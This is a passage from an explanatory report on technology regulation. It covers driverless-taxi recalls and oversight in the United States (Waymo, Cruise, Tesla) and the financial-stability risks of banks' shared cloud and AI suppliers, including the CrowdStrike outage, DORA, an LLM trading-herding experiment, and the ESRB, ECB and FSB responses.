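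Expiring approvals would let patients benefit from a useful device while its maker gathered evidence in ordinary hospitals. But a hospital that had reorganised its work around the device might struggle to give it up when the approval lapsed, and the FDA would face pressure to extend the approval. The proposal would not cover exempt software unless Congress or the FDA narrowed the exemption. Hospitals have to test that software themselves, as Michigan did with Epic's model, and a small hospital may lack the patients and statisticians to do so.

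## Driverless taxis in the United States, 2023 to 2026

A driverless-taxi company does not need federal approval for its driving software, either at the start or when it sends an update to every car, comparable to the FDA agreement that a company needs before it sells X-ray software. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service, with over half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Available evidence suggests that its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, but they have also passed stopped school buses, driven into freeway construction zones and blocked streets during a power cut.

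### Federal rules and state permits

The federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving, a division that dates from when every vehicle had a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA checks afterwards. None of the standards tests how well software drives.

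The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learns about faulty driving software mainly after it has reached the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, the most serious within a few days. The rule covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report under it when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Companies must also tell NHTSA when they find a safety defect and fix it free of charge, which American law calls a recall.

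A software recall seldom takes a car off the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send a correction to every car without notifying any customers. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed five recalls:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, finished before the recall |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and new maps until a remedy was ready |
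| 26E035, June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, then a return to freeways |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Moving off after an officer had signalled the car to stop | 4,488 | Software update, finished before the recall |

Waymo filed its flood recall before it had a remedy. NHTSA accepted the filing but told the company to submit an amended report describing the eventual correction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the last two recalls covered all of Waymo's driverless vehicles. A recall in May 2025 covered only 1,212, so a fault in shared software can now affect several times as many cars.

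States decide who may operate driverless taxis on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses companies to carry paying passengers. Local governments usually have less power. Since 2017, for instance, Texas has barred its cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles.

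### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. That August the Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

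On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They tried to play a video of the crash in the meetings, but a poor internet connection interfered in some of them. They did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had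 set out to deceive them.

The DMV said that it first heard of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software.

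In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding the taxi service that December.

The DMV also judged the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid. But the human driver had caused the first collision, and an official who knew only about that collision would have had little reason to examine the Cruise car's software, which made the dangerous decision afterwards. As with Boeing's simulator result, the company held the evidence that would have changed the regulator's assessment, and the regulator had no independent way to get it.

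### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes the company's explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

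A small shortage of staff can cause a long delay. Suppose that employees can answer 30 requests a minute and that the cars normally send 10. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for a reply. On an ordinary day, the same staff would be idle most of the time, and the company's records would show no problem.

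The confirmation request was a safety measure that worked for a single car at a broken signal but failed because every car needed it at the same time. This was a common-mode failure of the human safeguard, and each car's driving software could have been working as designed.

Smith considers other explanations. Cars may have blocked one another, so that employees had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A wider loss of mobile networks could also have cut the cars off from help. Smith also argues that a car that merely pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for advice may not deserve the industry's "Level 4" label. A Level 4 system is supposed to handle all driving within its permitted area and reach a safe stop without human help.

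Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and streets blocked by stranded cars. European rules require trading firms to show each year that their systems can handle twice their recent peak in messages. A regulator could test taxi companies' emergency plans in a similar way, by requiring each company to simulate a citywide power cut and show that its staff could keep up, or that its cars could get out of the way without them.

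### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes did not. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software included a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and move the car on to clear the road.

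The feature had caused no such trouble before the August release, when an improvement to one part of the software changed the effect of another. To catch this kind of problem, the FDA expects a plan for updating medical software to include a check on the features that should stay the same. Nobody outside Waymo had to review the August release.

Waymo found the first known case of its cars illegally passing a school bus, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car in Georgia drove around a bus that was letting off children. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that other incidents had probably happened. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, eventually documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Tanya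 Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused because it considered its latest software changes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Those changes reached every car between 5 and 17 November, and the formal recall followed on 10 December, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described a January 2026 case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software did much of what it should have done. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and its software then sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No",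 and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo did.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports, based on the filing, that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo responded that it has improved its cars' behaviour and has "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

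The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The installation ended about eight weeks after the first known case, and the new query came about 50 weeks after that. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents in that time, 60 of them after the update. The rate would have fallen from five a week to 1.2, or by 76%, even before allowing for school holidays and a larger fleet. If 90 had happened after the update, the rate would have risen from 1.25 a week to 1.8. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without the confidential total and the dates.

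Either way, Waymo had presented the problem as solved and had refused a temporary restriction for that reason. The January case also suggests that a software fix might not be enough, because part of the fault lay in the question sent to a remote employee and in the employee's answer.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its first recorded trouble with freeway construction came in April 2026, when six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures.

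On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one such incident, described signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

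Waymo stopped freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

By autumn Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing Waymo's filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to the DMV, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but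 only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

Waymo said nobody was hurt in these freeway incidents. Pulling over after a collision, getting out of a bus's way and steering clear of a hazard are all sensible things for a car to do, but in the freeway incidents, the school-bus fault and Cruise's crash, the software did one of them when something else mattered more. Engineers can correct the order of priorities for a situation they have seen, but the next closure may combine them in a way they have not tested.

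### California's restriction short of suspension

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving on any California freeway without a human at the wheel, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order, made public six days later, covers testing and commercial service and has no end date. Before the DMV lifts it, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The company also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles.

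The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, the DMV can now limit particular parts of a driverless fleet's operations on safety grounds, and police can cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The power to cite companies fills a gap in traffic law, which was written on the assumption that a driver would receive the ticket. The power to limit operations gives the DMV a formal alternative to suspending a permit. In 2023, Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request, and when the DMV lost confidence in the company, it shut down the whole driverless service.

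A targeted restriction is much less disruptive than suspending the entire service. Waymo's cars still run on California's surface streets, where the company has most of its experience. Passengers lose some routes, and trips across a large city take longer and may cost more compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A regulator may also impose a targeted restriction sooner, because it does not have to be sure that the entire service is unsafe.

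Deciding when to lift the restriction is hard. Waymo thought its June update was good enough to return to freeways, and the cars then drove for three months before the October incidents in the recall filing. A few more months without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the cars are ready. The DMV could instead ask for tests on many varied staged closures, including some with missing cones or an officer whose signals contradict the signs. Waymo can still gather freeway experience with specialists behind the wheel, but they would need to record what the software was about to do when they took over.

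### A car without a steering wheel

Waymo adapts ordinary cars, which keep their pedals and steering wheels and meet the federal standards in the usual way. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car complied with every applicable standard and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency estimates that there are 1,000 of the vehicles and asks what process and technical data Tesla relied on. It will consider how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. Many of the standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. A manufacturer might argue that a standard for how brake pedals must work does not apply to a car without a pedal. NHTSA might answer that the standard's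 purpose, to ensure a reliable way to stop the car, still applies.

Federal law also lets a manufacturer ask NHTSA for an exemption if it can show that its vehicle is as safe without the required equipment, though an exemption usually limits the number of vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, also certified a vehicle without manual controls, and NHTSA investigated. The agency closed the investigation in 2025 when it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads.

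Passengers were already riding in the Cybercab when NHTSA opened the audit, which shows how late a regulator can enter a dispute under self-certification. The audit covers only whether the vehicle meets equipment standards. Even if NHTSA accepts all of Tesla's reasoning, it will not have determined whether the software can recognise a school bus.

### Waymo's crash rate and human drivers

The most detailed comparison with human drivers is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They compared the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the areas Waymo served. They adjusted the human injury figures for unreported crashes and counted every crash, regardless of who caused it.

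| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |

The researchers all worked for Waymo, which paid for the study and supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's public reports, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figure. The differences are so large that a modest error in either the crash count or the mileage would not remove them.

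The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it rests on only two crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate. If Waymo had been lucky and its true average over that distance was seven, the reduction would be 46%. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths, which RAND calculated would require 275 million miles without a death.

Insurance claims provide a second check, and they come closer to measuring fault because they depend on who is liable. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving and found two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected from human drivers. Compared with recent human-driven cars that had modern safety equipment, the reduction was 90%. This comparison matters because a new Jaguar with automatic braking would probably have fewer crashes than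 the average car, whoever was driving. Swiss Re had worked with Waymo before, so it was not disinterested, but it has a commercial reason to estimate claims correctly.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. A newspaper analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

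### What an average leaves out

Neither comparison provides much evidence about freeway driving. Kusano and colleagues matched Waymo to human driving on surface streets, and Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until ten months after their data ended. A collision at 65 miles an hour is also far more likely to kill than one at 25, particularly if the car hits a road worker.

The school-bus violations would not appear in a crash rate, because no Waymo hit a child while passing a bus. But schools in Austin and Atlanta documented only 25 violations, and a run of 25 without a collision is statistically compatible with a collision rate as high as one in nine. The true risk is surely much lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians, but 25 violations are too few to establish that. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.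 Five did so in Austin that January morning, which suggests that it is common. However, a mistake by one Waymo, unlike one by a human driver, makes the same mistake more likely in 3,000 other cars, because they share its software.

Crash rates also combine many versions of the software. Those 56.7 million miles all came before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault. A worse release could introduce a new cause of crashes across the whole fleet within weeks, and the average crash rate for earlier versions would not predict it. Waymo installs updates in stages, which limits this risk if someone notices the fault early. The first known school-bus case came in September 2025, within days of the broad release, but the correction did not reach every car until eight weeks later.

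The power cut is the clearest example of harm not captured in these statistics. A stopped car that hits nobody can still hold up an ambulance, and hundreds of them can block streets that a city needs in an emergency. Smith argues that fire and police departments in cities such as San Francisco already subsidise the industry by dealing with its stranded vehicles.

### The harm of keeping the cars off the road

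If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, suspending the service would also lead to injuries. According to the published figures, Waymo's cars had 11 fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 0.19 fewer per million miles. At Waymo's October 2025 rate of two million miles a week, a year without the service would mean roughly 20 more of these crashes, or about 11 if the true reduction was 46%. This estimate assumes that human drivers of average safety would make the same trips. Some passengers would take a train or stay at home instead, which would lower the number, while Waymo's growth since October 2025 would raise it.

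This is a strong argument against a full suspension for a fault confined to one kind of road, but a much weaker one against the freeway ban, because the evidence that Waymo is safer comes from streets that the ban leaves open. The ban may move some trips to surface streets, where human drivers crash more often per mile than on freeways, and others to human-driven cars. Nobody has published enough freeway data to show whether the ban will raise or lower total injuries.

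The same reasoning applies to the request by Austin's schools in 2025 that Waymo keep its cars parked while children were boarding and leaving buses. This would have taken the cars off the road for a few hours on school days, when each pass of a bus put a child at some risk, and left them running for the rest of the week. The pause would have caused little disruption, and it could have lasted until someone other than Waymo had confirmed that the update worked. But the school district had no authority over the cars, and NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter what it planned to do but did not order it to stop.

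## Banks that depend on the same software and AI suppliers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but it showed how one supplier can stop work at thousands of organisations whose own systems are in order. Financial supervisors now worry that a failure at a cloud or AI supplier could disrupt banks in the same way.

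### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. The file of 19 July contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory that it should not have touched. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

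Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so CrowdStrike's tests had never exposed the mismatch. A program that checked new files before release also had an error and passed this one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it could not send a correction to computers that would not start. In many offices, technicians had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand.

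The affected computers were less than 1% of those running Windows, but many belonged to organisations that other people depend on. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. Doctors in England lost access to patient records, emergency call centres in several American states had trouble answering calls, and customers of Capitec, a large South African bank, could not pay by card. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Banks accounted for $1.15 billion of this and health care for $1.94 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total.

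CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of Falcon itself, and cautious ones ran an older version. But customers could not delay the small files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of these computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed, most within minutes, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. If losses had fallen in proportion, they would have been $54 million instead of $5.4 billion. After the accident, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages.

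Staging delays files that protect computers against attacks already under way. If a company holds one back for a day, 99% of its customers go without that protection for the day. Staging also works best for faults that appear quickly. An hour's wait would not reveal that an update was corrupting a few records a week.

### What a bank cannot see

A careful bank might run its payments on one company's cloud and keep its backup with another. If the second company rents its computers from the first, both systems depend on the first company without the bank knowing it. The bank may be able to find this out by asking, but it cannot learn how many of its competitors have made the same arrangement.

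Suppose six of a country's ten largest banks use cloud company A and four use company B, which runs part of its service on A's machines. Each bank's records show an ordinary contract with a reputable supplier. Only someone who combines all ten banks' records, including those on subcontractors, can see that a failure at A would affect every bank. In a mild example on 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia left customers of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain without access to their accounts for part of the day.

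Programs that a bank buys from different vendors may contain the same general-purpose AI model, and the model's provider may rent computers from the cloud company that the bank already uses. In its draft guidance on AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned about this reliance on a few providers of cloud services, hardware and models, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

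An AI model is also harder to replace quickly than cloud storage. Files stay the same when a bank copies them to another cloud, but a different model will give different answers to the same loan application, so the bank would have to test it before relying on it. A bank can prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, though that model's provider may lack the capacity if most other banks have chosen the same backup.

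### Bringing suppliers under supervision

Banking supervisors have traditionally had very little power over the companies that sell to banks. They could tell a bank to write a better contract, but a single bank has limited influence over a supplier the size of Microsoft. The European Union and the United Kingdom have both passed laws that apply directly to suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important services. Supervisors can combine these registers to see where firms rely on the same suppliers, an overview no single bank has. Firms must also have a plan for leaving each supplier of a critical function. They must report major incidents, with a first notice within four hours of classifying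 an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, used the registers to decide which suppliers were critical. They considered how many firms depended on a supplier, how important those firms were and how easily they could switch. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Bloomberg. It included neither CrowdStrike nor any company whose main business is developing AI models. Supervisors therefore oversee AI models partly through the cloud companies that host them, which may know little about how a model behaves.

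In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules for such companies took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

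| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The ESAs | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators |
| What the supplier must do | Supply information, admit inspectors and answer recommendations within 60 days | Map the resources behind its services, test them against severe disruption, rehearse its incident plan and report incidents to regulators and customers |
| What supervisors can order | Information and inspections, but only recommendations on how the supplier runs its services | Specific actions, by direction |
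| If the supplier refuses | Publicity, daily penalties for withholding information and, as a last resort, an order to banks to suspend or end their use of the service | Public censure, or limits on the services it may sell to financial firms |

The European penalty can reach 1% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with yearly revenue of €365 billion would pay up to €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion in all. That should be enough to get inspectors the access they need. But the penalty enforces the duty to provide information, so a supplier that provides everything requested can still reject a recommendation and explain why.

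The last resort in both systems is difficult to use because ordering every bank to leave a large cloud company would cause much of the disruption supervisors were trying to prevent, and the supplier knows this. Routine powers, such as inspection, are probably more useful. An inspector who had asked CrowdStrike in 2023 how it released its detection files would have learned that they went to all customers at once, which no bank's own tests would have revealed.

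### Similar models and simultaneous selling

An outage of a shared service makes banks fail together, but banks can also do harm together when everything works. If many firms use similar models for investment advice, the models may respond to a piece of bad news by recommending the same sale. The price falls, the models treat the lower price as more bad news, and they recommend selling again. Each firm has acted sensibly on the advice it received, and none can tell from its own records that others received the same advice.

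The FSB draft gave this as a reason for concern about shared models and data. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to make crises more intense because it reacts to shocks so quickly. The opposite view is that AI might calm the market, because people already follow each other into bubbles and panics, whereas a program could calculate instead of copying others.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested part of this at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They repeated a laboratory trading experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with language models. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon.

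The experiment worked as follows:

1. A computer decided whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, with equal probability, and told no one.
2. Eight traders each said what they would do if they received a good hint about the value and what they would do if they received a bad one.
3. The computer picked one trader and gave that trader a hint, which was right 70% of the time. The trader's choice became a real trade.
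4. The others saw the trade but not the hint. The price moved according to a formula, and the next turn began.

Traders herd when they buy after others have bought, regardless of their own hint. In one version of the experiment, herding is never profitable. The price is calculated as if every trade reflected a hint, so one purchase raises it from 50 to 70 and a second raises it to 84.5. The two purchases imply two good hints. If the next trader gets a bad hint, it cancels one of them, and the asset is worth 70 on average. That is less than the price of 84.5, so the trader should sell.

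In a second version, the formula treats most trades as random noise, so two purchases raise the price only to 57.9. A trader with a hint knows that the earlier buyers probably had hints too. Even if the trader's own hint is bad, the asset is worth about 68.6 on average, so it is profitable to buy as the earlier traders did.

| Result | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both hints, fast-moving price | 46% | 61% |
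| Followed both hints, slow-moving price | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint | About 20% | 0% to 9% |

The models herded less than the professionals, partly because they made a mistake. In about two thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the hint alone, as 70 or 30, and ignored what the earlier trades implied. At a price of 84.5, a trader who does this sells whichever hint it gets, because both values are below the price. All the cases in the last row where models ignored their hints were of this kind, with the models trading against the crowd. In the second version, the models never herded, although herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions.

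An investment firm would want to correct that mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The untuned models' calm behaviour may therefore disappear once firms adapt them to make money.

The experiment does not test the main fear about similar models. Each trader's hint came from a separate draw, so eight traders who followed their own hints would often disagree. In a real market, a hundred copies of one model may all process the same central bank statement. Their assessments would be nearly identical, so if each acted on its own assessment, they would all sell without copying one another. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the concern about firms using the same models but say they did not study it, so their result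 is evidence only about imitation.

In another test, the researchers changed the colours of the hints, which had been white for good and blue for bad. When they made good hints red and bad ones green, against the usual association, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. Across the four models, an average of a quarter of decisions were wrong, but in a market where every trader used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every decision would have been wrong, and traders given the same hint would all have erred in the same direction.

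The study was also limited to one asset and eight turns, and it left out borrowed money and client withdrawals, which often force real firms to sell. Its models are now old. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference discussion of the study, Liu points out that AI may increase or reduce herding, and that herding may or may not make markets unstable. Other experiments that Hansen and Lee describe had mixed results. In one, language models priced assets close to their true value. In another, they shared a preference for the shares of large companies, which could push many portfolios the same way without any imitation.

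Supervisors could test directly whether firms' investment models react alike. They could give the models of 20 firms the same invented week of bad news, add up the sales each model recommended, and compare the total with what the market could absorb. Until someone does this, the main protection is the trading halts and order limits adopted after the 2010 crash, which slow a sell-off by many firms without making it smaller.

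### AI and the time available to repair software

Shared software exposes banks to attackers as well as accidents. On 25 June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that the most capable AI models are a source of systemic risk. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026) reports that the board had just raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe".

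*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026) argues mainly that AI is shortening the time banks have to fix weaknesses in their software. Researchers who find a weakness in a program usually give its maker 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish the details. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a known weakness into a working attack, which gave banks time to test and install the patch. The newest models can build such an attack in minutes or hours. They also find more weaknesses, so banks will have more patches to install and less time for each.

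This conflicts with the lesson of the CrowdStrike accident. Testing every repair for a week and installing it in stages protects a bank from a faulty update but leaves it open to attack for longer. The ESRB expects that some banks may have to choose between thorough testing and fast installation. If many of them cut their tests for the same urgent repair, a mistake in it would reach all of them on the same day. A possible compromise is to stage the installation over hours instead of days, which would have caught the faulty CrowdStrike file but would miss faults that take longer to appear.

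The warning also describes three imbalances. Most of the leading AI companies are outside the EU, and several restrict access to their strongest models, so European banks may have to defend themselves without tools that others have. Attackers can use a new model immediately, while banks must first satisfy their own controls and regulators. Large banks can afford specialists that small ones cannot, although a weak small bank can endanger the banks it is connected to. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders too over the next few years, but only after a period of higher risk.

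The size of that risk is hard to judge because the warning gives no probability or estimate of losses, and an attack that stopped several major banks at once would have no close precedent. The mechanism is still plausible, and the precautions would be useful against ordinary attackers.

### The ECB's letter

An ESRB warning does not oblige anyone to act. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, can demand a response, and did so on 7 July, the day the warning appeared. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, wrote to the banks' chief executives as chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board and asked each for an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to cover:

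- a list of the bank's systems, including outside software, with priority for those exposed to the internet;
- faster repair of weaknesses, with enough staff to do it;
- better monitoring for intrusions, including by AI tools under human oversight;
- budgets, training and checks on whether suppliers can keep up;
- replacement or extra protection of outdated systems;
- recovery from an attack, with exercises that include the loss of a cloud service.

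The letter created no new rules. Buch based the request on DORA and told banks that they remain fully accountable for services they buy from others. To allow time for the work, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider other delays case by case. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) connects the short-term measures with "Mythos-class" models, named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The ECB describes a lasting change that does not depend on any one tool.

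The ECB also promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison may be more useful than the individual plans, because plans that are reasonable separately could be dangerous together. For example, 40 banks might all intend to move to the same backup cloud in an emergency, or to buy their defences from the same AI company. The request for AI-based defences makes a shared supplier quite likely, since few companies can provide them. The letter lets each bank decide how to balance repairing systems quickly against keeping them stable.

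### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB published the final version of its guidance on 15 October 2026, after a draft in June. It addresses financial firms everywhere, and none of it is binding. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) sets out the subjects of the draft, and the final version kept the number at twelve. Four concern the whole firm:

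1. The board decides what the firm wants from AI and oversees its use.
2. Named people are responsible for it.
3. The firm includes AI in its ordinary management of risk.
4. It adapts its skills and controls as the technology changes.

Six concern each use of AI:

5. The firm assesses how important and how risky the use is, at the start and later.
6. It chooses a model that suits the purpose.
7. It makes sure that the data are accurate, complete and secure.
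8. It considers how far anyone can explain the results, and adds other controls where they cannot.
9. It tests the system and keeps monitoring it.
10. People oversee it, more closely where the risk is higher.

The last two deal with cyber and technology risk (11) and with outside suppliers (12).

The FSB changed its advice on AI agents more than the rest of its guidance. The draft had told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this and warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Firms should also decide in advance when an agent must ask for human approval. For example, a bank might let an agent pay known suppliers up to €5,000 but require a person to approve larger payments and payments to new payees.

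Banks' trade associations want the FSB's practices to stay voluntary. GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial market firms, asked the FSB to keep the practices general and proportionate, and objected to turning them and the FSB's case studies into prescriptive rules. A small insurer that uses AI to sort its post does not need the same controls as a bank whose AI agents move money. The FSB's change of mind supports GFMA's position, because a law copying the June draft would have required firms to follow advice that the FSB dropped four months later. The FSB also says in its final report that firms take a risk by not adopting AI, since they may become worse at detecting attacks (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)).

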